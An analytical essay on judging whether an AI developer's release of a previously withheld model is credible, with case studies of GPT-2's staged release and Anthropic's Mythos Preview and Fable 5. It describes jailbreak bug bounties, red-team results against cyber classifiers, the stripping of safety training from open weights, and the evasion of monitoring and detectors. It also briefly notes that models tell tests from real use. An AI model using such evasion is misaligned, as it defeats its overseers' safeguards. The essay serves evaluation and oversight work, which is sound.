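# Withholding an AI model as dangerous and releasing it later: what evidence makes the change credible

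## What has to be shown when a withheld model is released

AI developers sometimes withhold a finished model because they judge it too dangerous for the general public. When a developer widens access weeks or months later, outsiders have to work out whether the danger has shrunk, whether someone has found a way to contain it, or whether the company just wants to sell its product.

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds and exploits software flaws with little human help. In June it began selling the public Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with new safeguards. Safeguards are the refusals, filters, monitoring and access rules a developer uses to prevent misuse. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, the company had considered all existing safeguards insufficient less than three months earlier. Both decisions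 may have been right, but a company that was wrong to release its model could have published much the same announcement, so the announcement can't establish that the release was justified.

### Forms of access, and what a developer can take back

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of release: fully closed, staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. With API access, the customer's software sends requests to a model on the developer's servers. Staged release is a timetable in which the developer widens access in steps and leaves time between them to look for harm. A developer can also limit any of these channels to people whose identity and purpose it has checked, which is called vetted access. When a developer decides to release a model it had withheld, how much of that release it can reverse matters most.

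| Form of access | Who can use the model | What the developer can still take back |
|---|---|---|
| Private use | The developer's own staff | Everything |
| Vetted hosted access | Checked people and organisations | Any user's access, or the whole programme |
| Public hosted access | Anyone who signs up | The same, with many more customers to disappoint |
| Vetted download | Checked recipients, on their own machines | Future downloads only |
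| Published weights | Anyone | Nothing that someone has already copied |

Developers have fairly fine control over how they restrict or withdraw a hosted model. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists five options: blocking particular users, capping their usage, restricting the model's features or filtering its answers, prohibiting certain uses, and shutting the model down. None of these recalls an answer already given, so an attacker who obtained a working exploit before the developer closed the account still has it. Anthropic also reports large-scale attempts to train rival models on Claude's answers, so some of a model's ability can be copied through a hosted service. Customers also come to depend on a model, as O'Brien and colleagues point out, and a company that withdraws one risks its income, its reputation and its competitive position.

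A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, cannot reverse the release. Toh and Jain (2026) find in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that a host cannot monitor, limit, revoke, update or discontinue any copy that someone has downloaded. They cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing. Plans to release a model gradually can also fail. Stability AI meant to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but Solaiman notes that the weights leaked after 12 days.

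A developer can therefore treat a hosted release partly as a trial that it can stop, but it needs all of its evidence before it publishes weights.

### Five safety grounds for widening access

A developer that widens access on safety grounds is claiming at least one of five things: that it had overestimated the danger, that its safeguards have improved, that defenders are now ready, that the capability is available elsewhere, or that the benefits are larger than it had thought. Evidence for one of these claims often does nothing to support another.

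If the developer overestimated the danger, only the measurement has changed since the model was withheld. The developer must then provide a better measurement of uplift, meaning the help a model gives a wrongdoer beyond what other available tools already give, and explain what the earlier measurement got wrong. A low score on a new test is weak evidence that the model lacks the dangerous ability, because the testers may have failed to draw it out. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks for a positive control, in which testers run the same procedure on a model known to have the ability and report how often they find it. Laboratories routinely build such reference models, but almost none publish the resulting figure. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes how frontier models, those at or near the highest capability of their time,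 increasingly distinguish a test from real use, which further complicates testing.

A developer that justifies release by citing better safeguards concedes that the model itself is dangerous, so the evidence should cover how the whole system performs under attack. It should include how many people tried to jailbreak the system (prompt it past its safeguards), how skilled they were, how long they had and how far they got. The developer should also report the rate of false positives (harmless requests that the system blocks), because a filter could stop every attack by blocking every request, which would make the model useless. This evidence applies only while the developer runs the safeguards, so it can support hosted access but gives almost no support for publishing the weights.

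Whether defenders are ready depends on conditions outside the company. For cyberattacks, the share of affected machines running the fixed version would be a better measure than the number of flaws defenders have found, because a flaw stays open until someone writes a fix and users install it. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there is little concrete evidence that measures to make society more resilient to AI risks work, and tools that help defenders may also help attackers. Outsiders also have trouble repeating defenders' work with a withheld model. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) examines Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview. Researchers outside the programme had only public models to work with.

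A developer who argues that a model's capability is already available elsewhere has to show that the release would add little to existing risk. This added risk is called marginal risk, and assessing it requires comparing the model with rival models and ordinary tools, separately for each kind of misuse. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) applied this standard to earlier studies of open models and found many of them incomplete. Its own analysis found low marginal risk for one kind of misuse and considerable marginal risk for another. Two years later, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reported that most evaluations still lacked a systematic baseline.

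Comparative test scores, where they exist, can help check a developer's claim that everyone else already has the capability. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* reports that Mythos Preview scored 57.2 on one independent cyber test, against 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Anthropic's best public model at the time. The claim would have been false on those scores, though probably not for long. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open-weight models are six months to a year behind the closed frontier, so a developer can expect the claim to become true if it waits. The reasoning can also be circular, because each company can cite the others' releases to justify its own.

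The last ground for release is that the benefits are larger, so the risk is worth taking even though it has not decreased. Customer success stories chosen by the developer are weak evidence for this. The developer would need to show what early users achieved with the withheld model that they could not have achieved with the best public one, and to say who bears the risk and who benefits. Whether the benefits justify the risk is partly a value judgement that better testing will not settle.

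### Reasons that have nothing to do with safety

Companies also widen access because they want revenue. Axios reported that Fable 5 cost twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models and was the company's most expensive release yet. Computing capacity also affects access. Anthropic included Fable 5 in its subscriptions for two weeks, planned to remove it, and promised to restore it when capacity allowed. This schedule determined who could use the model, but Anthropic did not link it to risk.

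Competition gives developers reasons both to withhold models and to release them. Solaiman observes that developers may hold back training code and technical details for fear of rivals as well as for fear of misuse, and outsiders can't tell which fear is the reason. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (Foster, 2025) explains free and open releases as a market strategy for competing for technological leadership. Withholding can also bring publicity, because prospective customers take a warning that a model is too dangerous to sell as a sign that it is very capable.

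Imagine two developers. Each withholds a model in spring, citing danger, and releases it in summer, citing better safeguards. One of them spent the interval fixing its safeguards. The other spent it installing servers, and learned that a rival was about to launch. Their announcements could match word for word. Put in terms of probability, a statement should shift a listener's belief by the ratio

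P(statement | the claim is true) / P(statement | the claim is false),

and where both developers would issue the statement, that ratio is close to 1. None of this makes the profitable release a bad one. A company can have sound safeguards and a sales target in the same month. Its motives are simply a poor guide to whether the safeguards work, and so is its account of them.

### What makes a statement credible

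Economists study this problem as signalling. A sender knows something that a receiver does not, and the receiver has to judge it from what the sender does. In the best-known example, Michael Spence explained in 1973 how a degree can persuade an employer that an applicant is able, even if the applicant learned nothing useful, because able students find it easier to earn one. An applicant who merely claims to be able persuades nobody, because anyone can make the claim. In general, a statement is more persuasive the harder it would be to make if it were false.

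CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has applied the idea to AI. It distinguishes four kinds of signal: public commitments that tie the sender's hands, costs sunk at the outset, costs incurred later in instalments, and costs the sender can recover over time by behaving as promised. According to *Signaling With Commitment* (2023), contracts, institutions and reputation can all make a commitment binding. Three practical forms matter for the release of a withheld model.

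On the day it restricts access, a developer can publish the test it will use and the result that would lead it to release the model. If it later releases the model without that result, outsiders can see that it broke its commitment. A promise to release "when the safeguards are strong enough" does not bind the developer, because no result could contradict it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) calls for concrete, testable criteria for releasing weights. Kaur wants laboratories to register in advance the harms they will test for, the rates they aim to detect and their decision rule, so that they cannot reinterpret the results afterwards.

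Someone with no stake in the release should be able to check the developer's case for it. Toh and Jain compare three ways of deciding who may have access to which models: decisions by developers, legal thresholds set by regulators, and certification by an independent body, which they prefer. Developers can decide quickly, but their decisions are unverified. Legal thresholds are authoritative but slow and coarse. An independent checker is useful only if it has enough access to the model, enough time, and the freedom to publish unwelcome findings. Kaur adds that the checker should also examine the test's design, including whether the test could have caught the failure.

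An announcement is also more credible if the developer loses money by making it. A developer that withholds a model gives up sales, which is some reason to believe that it takes the danger seriously, though less reason if it lacked the computing capacity to serve the public anyway. A developer that releases the model starts earning from it, and would like to do so whether or not its safety case is sound, so the release announcement needs more outside support. Some spending adds little credibility. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the organisations with early access, but a firm might spend the same money to win customers. A binding promise to suspend the model after a defined kind of incident would be better evidence, because the developer loses little if the safeguards hold and a great deal if they fail.

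According to *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023), outsiders often lack the power to demand commitments and the means to assess them, and might do better to watch how an organisation conducts its ordinary business instead of relying on commitments. A company's record is some evidence, but it builds up over years, and a company can reverse its decision to withhold a model within weeks.

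### What a clean test proves: the rule of three

Much of the evidence for a release takes the form of a zero: testers tried to get past the safeguards and never succeeded. How much a zero is worth depends on the number of tries. Suppose the safeguards fail with probability *p* on each attempt, and the testers make *n* independent attempts. The chance that they see no failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the largest *p* that a clean record leaves plausible, set that chance at 5%:

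(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

By the rule of three, if no failures occur in *n* trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug regulators require the same calculation for side effects that did not appear in a trial.

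In Kaur's example, a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts. The rule puts the upper limit on the rate of harmful answers at 3/520, or just under 0.6%; the exact figure is 0.57%, about one in 174. If the public then sent a million comparable requests, the test result would be compatible with anything from no harmful answers to about 5,700.

Even that modest conclusion depends on several assumptions. The trials have to be independent, and 520 prompts that rephrase a few dozen ideas contain less information than 520 distinct ones. Kaur counts a hundred probes as one trial if an expert adjusts each probe based on the last. A report that testers spent a certain number of hours without breaking the model gives no *n*. The tests also have to resemble real attacks, and the testers have to notice a failure when it happens. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking of any "zero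 events" result how thorough the detection was, how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. Finally, the failure rate has to stay constant, which it will not if one attacker finds a jailbreak and posts it online.

A team's failure to break a model's safeguards can still be strong evidence that they work. Suppose the team would break weak safeguards nine times in ten and strong ones once in ten. If it fails, the odds that the safeguards are strong rise ninefold. Kaur calculates that a fixed list of prompts aimed at a rare harm would need about 4,400 entries to provide equally strong evidence. If the team would break weak and strong safeguards equally often, its failure provides no evidence of their strength.

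The amount of evidence needed depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who starts out undecided and thinks an unsafe release is a hundred times worse than a needless delay. This regulator needs 915 clean trials to tell a harm rate of one in 100 from half that rate, and 92,097 to do the same for a rate of one in 10,000. An unsafe release is worse if nobody can reverse it, so both numbers rise in that case.

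### Four questions for every case

The same four questions apply whether the thing held back is an AI model, a drug, a vaccine or a scientific paper.

1. What did the decision-makers say when they restricted access? The reason they gave, and any condition for lifting the restriction, fix what later evidence has to address.
2. What did they show when they widened access? New data, a new safeguard and a new opinion are different things, and an announcement can run them together.
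3. Who checked? It matters whether the checkers had a stake in the answer, and whether they could examine the thing itself or only a description of it.
4. Could anyone undo the step? If so, it matters who had the power to do it, how quickly they could act, and what would have remained in circulation afterwards.

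## GPT-2: nine months from "too dangerous" to full publication

GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in 2019, is the earliest of the AI cases. Willison (2024) noted in *GPT-2 five years later* that by June 2024 anyone could train a model of its class for about $20. The episode is still worth studying because OpenAI published its reasons and much of its evidence as it went along, and because enough time has passed to see which of its fears came true.

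### What OpenAI withheld, and what it said

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from eight million web pages. Given an opening sentence, the model would continue it, sometimes coherently for a page or more, though a good result usually took a few tries. OpenAI estimated that it succeeded about half the time on well-covered topics such as Brexit, and less often on technical ones. The full model had about 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, more than ten times as many as its predecessor.

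On February 14, 2019, OpenAI published a paper, some code for generating text and a small version of the model with 124 million parameters. It withheld the larger versions, the training code and the training data. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists four misuses that worried the company: misleading news articles, impersonation of people online, automated abuse or fake posts on social media, and automated spam and phishing. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director at the time of the release, conceded in *Import AI 375* (2024) that the company had not run enough experiments to justify each item. He wrote that it had studied synthetic news but had no experiment to back up the worry about impersonation.

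In its announcement, OpenAI cited "concerns about malicious applications" and called its decision to withhold the full model an experiment, saying "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". Headlines described GPT-2 as "too dangerous to release", a phrase that does not appear in the announcement. According to The Next Web, OpenAI wasn't sure that the model was safe but hadn't meant journalists to think it knew the model was dangerous, and it was more worried about text generators in general than about GPT-2. OpenAI is partly to blame for the confusion, because its embargoed email to selected journalists mixed news of the model with the ethics of releasing such models.

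The difference affects what OpenAI owed the public later, because a developer that has declared a model dangerous has to explain what changed, while one that has admitted to not knowing has to find out whether the model is dangerous. OpenAI did not say beforehand what finding would settle the matter, and promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It also acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model, so it hoped only to gain time by withholding it.

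### Four sizes in nine months

| Date (2019) | Parameters | Published alongside | Main reasons OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Paper and sampling code | Larger versions might be misused |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, a simple detector | Much less risky than the full model, and many others could build one like it |
| August | 774 million | Technical report, template agreement for sharing models | Research with partners, useful applications, no misuse found |
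| November | 1,558 million | A better detector, updated report | Little more convincing than the 774-million model, no strong evidence of misuse |

OpenAI's early posts count the three smaller models slightly differently, at 117, 345 and 762 million parameters.

OpenAI first used the phrase "staged release" in its May update, and MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) describes the approach as a revision of the company's stance. In November OpenAI referred to its "original staged release plan", but its February announcement contains no plan to release the full model.

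In August OpenAI said that it expected to publish the full model in a few months, but that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model could change this. Outsiders therefore knew what kind of news might stop the release, but not how much misuse would be enough. In November OpenAI added that going ahead would give other developers a test case of a complete staged release, which is a reason to publish whatever the risk.

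### How convincing readers found the text

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain of Politiwatch tested whether people believed news stories written by GPT-2. In their early experiments, a person chose the most readable stories before readers saw them. Readers found the 355-million-parameter model's stories credible about 66% of the time and the two larger models' stories about 75% of the time, close to the figure for real New York Times articles, according to OpenAI's technical report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). The August post, in which OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter model, gives 72% for GPT-2 in one group of readers and 83% for the Times. OpenAI wrote in that post that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models.

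In October Kreps and McCain reported a second experiment, this time without anyone hand-picking the stories. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of three models, all from the first sentence of one Times article about the seizure of a North Korean ship, and a program removed stray text such as advertisements. The researchers recruited 200 people per model through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each person read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was from 1 to 4, and the researchers combined the ratings into a score between 1 and 10. The 355-million model averaged 6.07, the 774-million model 6.72 and the full model 6.91.

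The gap of 0.19 points between the two largest models was not statistically significant, and OpenAI said in November that it made the company more inclined to release the full one. But a gap that a survey fails to detect may still exist, and Kreps and McCain expected this one to become significant with more respondents. Suppose, for illustration, that individual scores had a standard deviation of 2 points. The standard error of the difference between two groups of 200 would be

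2 × √(1/200 + 1/200) = 0.2,

and the 95% interval for the gap would run from about −0.2 to 0.6. The upper end is nearly as large as the 0.65-point rise from the 355-million model to the 774-million one, which OpenAI did consider significant. The full model also produced more of the very best stories. Nineteen readers gave it top marks on all three questions, against 14 for the 774-million model, and a propagandist can throw away the failures.

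The comparison is also problematic because it measures the full model against one that OpenAI had already published. Any developer can make the next step look small this way by releasing enough sizes in between.

### Detectors and extremists

Readers' tendency to believe generated text would matter less if software could detect it. In May OpenAI published a simple detector based on the frequencies of words and word pairs. On an even mix of human and GPT-2 text, where guessing would score 50%, it was right 88% of the time for the smallest model and 74% for the largest. Those figures rose to 97% and 93% when each word was chosen from only the 40 most likely. By November OpenAI had a stronger detector, built on a language model called RoBERTa, that classified the full model's text with about 95% accuracy. Accuracy was lower on short texts and passed 90% only at around 70 words, longer than many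 social media posts.

OpenAI had estimated in August that a working detector would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. To see why 95% falls short, suppose machines write 1% of a million posts and the detector misclassifies 5% of both human and machine posts. It correctly flags 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written posts but also flags 49,500 posts by people, so about five in six flags are false. With 99.9% accuracy, about nine in ten flags would be right.

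OpenAI accepted that its detector could not work alone, so it could not have justified the release by saying that defenders were ready. It argued that publishing the weights would help researchers build better detectors. This was partly true, because researchers already had hundreds of thousands of sample outputs from May but needed the weights to study adapted versions of the model. Adapting the model was an obvious way to evade detection, and the simple detector's accuracy fell to 76% when OpenAI trained GPT-2 further on Amazon reviews.

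This kind of further training on a narrow set of texts is called fine-tuning, and the partner study of extremism examined it. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism fine-tuned four versions of GPT-2, one each on white supremacist manifestos, speeches by the leader of Islamic State, Marxist-Leninist works and anarchist writings. They gave every version the same opening words about the greatest danger facing the world, fed the last sentence of each output back in to extend it, and collected about 50 texts per version. Then they compared the most distinctive words in each group and sorted the texts by topic with a clustering algorithm.

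The texts fell into clear groups and used the vocabulary of their sources, although one "right-wing" output spent several lines attacking Christianity. GROVER, an existing detector, missed most of the fine-tuned text. But it almost never flagged human writing, so the researchers thought that even one or two flags per hundred posts from a single network would justify suspicion. They had not yet run their planned survey on whether readers could tell the texts from real propaganda. Their result still counted against publication, because it showed that one of the imagined misuses was feasible and anybody with the weights could repeat the exercise.

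These partners had no stake in the release and could work with the full model, which is more than most outside checkers get. But OpenAI's standard agreement required a partner to submit its manuscript to OpenAI 30 days before sending it to a publisher, and to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing. OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds, but it decided what counted as safety. It could also end the agreement with 30 days' notice. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access, so that auditors wouldn't have to fear losing it over an unflattering result.

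### The search for misuse

OpenAI also looked for people misusing the models it had already released. Its staff watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns, and talked to security experts and to policymakers in defence and intelligence. They divided potential wrongdoers into three tiers: amateurs, moderately skilled programmers who might build a spam tool, and well-funded groups, such as state-sponsored ones.

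People discussed misusing GPT-2, especially soon after the February headlines, and a few had explicit plans. They seemed to understand little about machine learning, and the discussion had died down by mid-May. By November OpenAI had seen no code or instructions for misuse and no actual cases, which it summed up as "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

Finding no misuse is reassuring only to the extent that the search would have detected it. If *d* is the chance that the search would have found misuse that was happening, finding nothing multiplies the odds of misuse by 1 − *d*, so a *d* of 0.9 cuts the odds by 90%, while a *d* of 0.1 cuts them by only 10%. The chance of detection may have been high for amateurs who boast on forums, but it was surely low for state agencies. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that such groups are notoriously hard to monitor and that OpenAI could not devote significant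 resources to them. They also knew of several governments that had experimented with GPT-2. The search was therefore informative mainly about the people least able to do serious damage. Howard, an AI researcher, thought a foreign government was the most likely culprit.

The search also concerned a weaker model than the one OpenAI was deciding whether to release. The public had never had access to the full 1,558-million-parameter model. The largest version that anyone could have misused had 774 million parameters and had been available for less than three months. Solaiman wrote in 2023 that substantial research on the social effects of a release takes weeks or months, and sometimes years. OpenAI could extend its findings to the full model only by assuming that the two models behaved alike, and it based that assumption mainly on the credibility survey, which found an inconclusive gap.

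Clark wrote in 2024 that every misuse on OpenAI's list had since happened, mostly with far better systems and on a smaller scale than the company had feared. Misuse spread once simple interfaces let people without technical skill use language models, as OpenAI's report had predicted. Nine months of monitoring a model released as downloadable code could not have tested that prediction. The monitoring could show at most that GPT-2 was not causing visible harm in 2019, and OpenAI seems to have been right about that.

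### The copies

While OpenAI was gathering evidence, other people were building their own GPT-2. The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) estimated the cost in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*. OpenAI's previous model had taken eight graphics processors a month to train. A model with ten times the parameters would need about 80 for a month, or ten rented servers at around $5,300 each. The total would be roughly $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. Howard expected a successful copy to take at least a couple of months.

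Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, had trained a model the size of the full GPT-2 by June and planned to publish it, but he changed his mind after talking to other researchers. His copy was also much worse than he had thought. His *Addendum* compares the two models on perplexity, where a lower score means better text prediction. On one test GPT-2 scored 8.63 and his model scored 109.47. Leahy had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI, and he blamed differences in his training setup. He doubted that his model wrote even as well as the smallest GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in February.

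By the end of August, two master's students at Brown University had published a full-size copy of GPT-2, including the weights, although neither had worked on language models before. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues put the computing cost at about $50,000 and reported perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most tests. They argued that if two students could do this, many others could too, so withholding the model protected nobody. The students had some help, because they adapted the code of GROVER, a similar model from another laboratory, and Google supplied the computing. But a determined wrongdoer could have found both the code and the money.

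By August, OpenAI knew of more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though none had then released a full-size model. By November, it acknowledged that others had published even larger models. Once the Brown students had published their weights, almost anyone could get an equivalent model elsewhere, which hardly anyone could do in February. Of the five safety grounds for widening access, availability elsewhere best supports the November release, more than anything OpenAI learned from its surveys or forum monitoring. The Brown model also provided evidence that OpenAI's own monitoring lacked, because the public had a full-size model for a couple of months and no visible wave of misuse followed.

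OpenAI may have encouraged these copies. Clark suspects fewer people would have copied the model if the company had published it in February, because some built theirs to prove OpenAI wrong. Howard said at the time that the hard part of a new technology is often showing that it can be done. By announcing the result, OpenAI had already given competitors the most useful information.

OpenAI published the weights at each stage, so it could not recall any of the models, including the full one released in November. Releasing the smaller models first meant that each irreversible step exposed a weaker model than the one still withheld, and trouble with the 774-million-parameter model would have been a reason to keep withholding the full one. By November, the Brown copy was already in circulation, so withholding the full model would have kept little from the public.

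### Needless alarm or useful rehearsal

Many researchers were angry from the first day. In tweets that Packt Hub collected, Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing reproducible science, and Mark Riedl said that secrecy inflated the model's reputation while preventing anyone from checking it. Matt Gardner complained that journalists had seen the results before scientists did. This was a fair objection, because for three months outsiders had to take the claims about the full model largely on trust.

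Hugh Zhang made the fullest case for release in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). Zhang distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. People who know that photographs can be faked are harder to fool, whereas knowing about a bomb does not protect anyone from it. On this view, the best defence against GPT-2 was to publicise it and let everyone try it. Zhang also feared that other laboratories would copy OpenAI's secrecy, and asked the company at least to commit to a release date. Awareness is a better defence against a faked speech than against a flood of ordinary-looking comments, because readers who learn to doubt every comment will also doubt the genuine ones.

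Eric Zelikman replied along those lines in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019). He worried about astroturfing, the use of fake accounts to make an opinion look popular, because a text generator makes it easy to do and hard to spot. He expected somebody to copy the model within months, and conceded that the governments and large companies with the most to gain could build their own. He still defended withholding it, because he thought researchers and lawmakers needed to practice working out their rules on a case with modest stakes before a harder one arrived.

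OpenAI's staged release had some influence on other developers. GROVER's developers also released their model in steps, and the AI company Hugging Face held back some of its own models. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that staged release had achieved little for a model so easy to copy, but might set a useful precedent. Clark said at the time that the field would need historical examples of handling high-stakes research and that OpenAI was creating one. Five years later, he still thought OpenAI had foreseen the right misuses, but that it had misjudged when they would come and how much they would matter. He no longer believed that anyone could control a technology whose price falls more than a hundredfold in five years.

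Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI, in a new safety post, agreed with its old critics that its caution over GPT-2 had been excessive. The company attributed that caution partly to a belief that human-level AI would arrive in one sudden leap. Miles Brundage, a co-author of the 2019 report who had since left OpenAI, said that no such belief had motivated the staged release. He said that publishing everything at once would probably have turned out fine, but that nobody could have known that in February 2019.

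## Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5: withheld in April 2026, released in June

Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only through hosted services, so it could limit access to about 50 organisations in April 2026 and reconsider later, whereas OpenAI could not take GPT-2 back once it had published the weights. Nine weeks later, on June 9, Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on public sale.

Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, is a newer model, not the one it withheld in April. Anthropic said in April that it did not plan to offer Mythos Preview itself to the public, but hoped to release models of the same class eventually. Fable 5 matches or slightly beats Mythos Preview on most hacking tests, so whatever made Mythos Preview dangerous was still present in June, behind new safeguards.

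### Why Anthropic held Mythos Preview back

In its April 7 announcement, Anthropic wrote that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Within a few weeks, Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in video software, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

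After finding a flaw, an attacker still has to write an exploit, the code that uses the flaw to break in. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that this step worried Anthropic's testers most. Mythos Preview could turn flaws into the building blocks of an exploit and then combine those blocks into a complete attack.

Anthropic responded with Project Glasswing, which gave defenders a head start. Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, could use the model to search their own systems for flaws. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software could do the same. The terms allowed only cybersecurity work.

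Outsiders could check little of this in April. Anthropic wrote that more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. For many of the flaws, it instead published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. Anyone who later receives the document can recompute the code and confirm that Anthropic had written the document by April 7. Such a claim would be hard to make if it were false. Willison, an independent software developer, found the security risks credible and thought that giving trusted teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off.

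Anthropic made no comparable commitment about ending the restriction. It said it needed to make progress on safeguards that detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs, and that it would test new ones on an upcoming, less risky Opus model. It didn't specify a test, a passing score or an outside judge. By June it described the same condition as safeguards "strong enough to reliably prevent misuse", which is much stricter than requiring progress.

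### A decision that no written rule required

Anthropic wrote that its decision to withhold Mythos Preview "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements", referring to its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. The statement appears in a footnote to the *System Card* (2026), the company's technical report on the model.

The report assesses four dangers under that policy: known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, models that act against their developers' intentions, and the automation of research. Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. Cyberattacks are not among the four, although they were the main reason for withholding the model.

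The company's second document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, does cover cyberattacks, and it sorts models into two tiers. A model in the lower tier gives meaningful technical help with known methods of attack but still depends on people for large operations. A model in the upper tier can run whole operations alone and develop new methods during them. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the new models placed even the unrestricted version in the lower tier. The company added safeguards anyway because it found the test results strong enough to worry about.

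So in April Anthropic withheld a model that its rules allowed it to sell, which counts in its favour.

The drawback appeared when Anthropic wanted to lift the restriction. If a written threshold had been in force, an outsider could have asked whether the model was still above it and whether the prescribed safeguards were in place. Without one, the restriction depended on Anthropic's judgement and ended when that judgement changed, and releasing the model too early would not have broken any rule.

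### One model in two versions

On June 9 Anthropic launched the same model under two names. It released Fable 5 to the public with the new safeguards, and gave Claude Mythos 5, with the cyber safeguards lifted, to the organisations that already had Mythos Preview. A spokesperson told Semafor that the two have the same capabilities but differ in what the safeguards allow.

Fable 5's main safeguard is a set of classifiers. For cyber requests, a detector that uses little compute monitors the model's internal activity on all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a second AI model, which helps decide whether to block the conversation. On most interfaces, a blocked request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best public model before Fable 5, instead of being refused, and the user is notified. The classifiers also cover biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model by training another on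 its answers, and work on building frontier models.

Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on models of this class, including business customers' traffic, for 30 days. It promised not to train on the data, to log every time an employee viewed it, and to delete it afterwards in almost all cases. An attacker can spread a harmful task over many innocent-looking requests, and Anthropic can spot the pattern only if it still has the earlier ones. Anthropic expects some jailbreaks to succeed and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale, but no test before launch could measure how well this works.

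According to Anthropic's early data, fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure does not measure how often the classifiers make mistakes, because it counts fallbacks on both harmless and harmful requests and leaves out attacks that the classifiers missed. It also averages over programmers, who may never trigger a classifier, and biologists, who trigger one constantly because most requests about biology and chemistry cause a fallback.

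### How hard testers tried to break the safeguards

The cyber classifiers catch nearly everything when nobody tries to evade them. On ExploitBench, a test of how far a model can get towards a working browser exploit, they flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 steps. Most of Anthropic's evidence concerns people and programs that tried to evade the classifiers, as attackers do.

Semafor reported the company as saying that none of the hackers it brought in had succeeded. The system card gives a more mixed picture.

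| Tester | What they attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak, two limited to single tasks |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting one attack, about five on another | One Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks, nothing universal |
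| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours | No success on a ransomware task |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5's final safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Partial success, with testing still under way at launch |

Anthropic defines a universal jailbreak as one that lets a user use the model as if it had no safeguards. A jailbreak that works only on a particular task is less dangerous, because the attacker has to start again for the next task.

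In its announcement Anthropic gave most prominence to the public bounty, with "over 1,000 hours" and no universal jailbreak. The rule of three needs a number of trials, and hours are not trials. Suppose, though, that every hour of effort has the same small chance *r* of producing a universal jailbreak, whatever happened in the hours before. The chance of a clean record after 1,000 hours is then e^(−1000*r*). Setting it at 5% gives

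e^(−1000*r*) = 0.05

*r* ≈ 3/1000 per hour,

or one universal jailbreak for every 333 hours of work. Eight people put in about that much in a week. At that rate, another 1,000 hours of the same effort would have a 95% chance of producing one, so the clean record is compatible with safeguards that would fail soon after launch. It is also compatible with safeguards that would hold for years.

Counting attempts makes the limit look far better, at 3 in 100,000, but the attempts are far from independent. Making 100,000 attempts in 1,000 hours means one every 36 seconds, and people working that fast are presumably varying their last idea most of the time.

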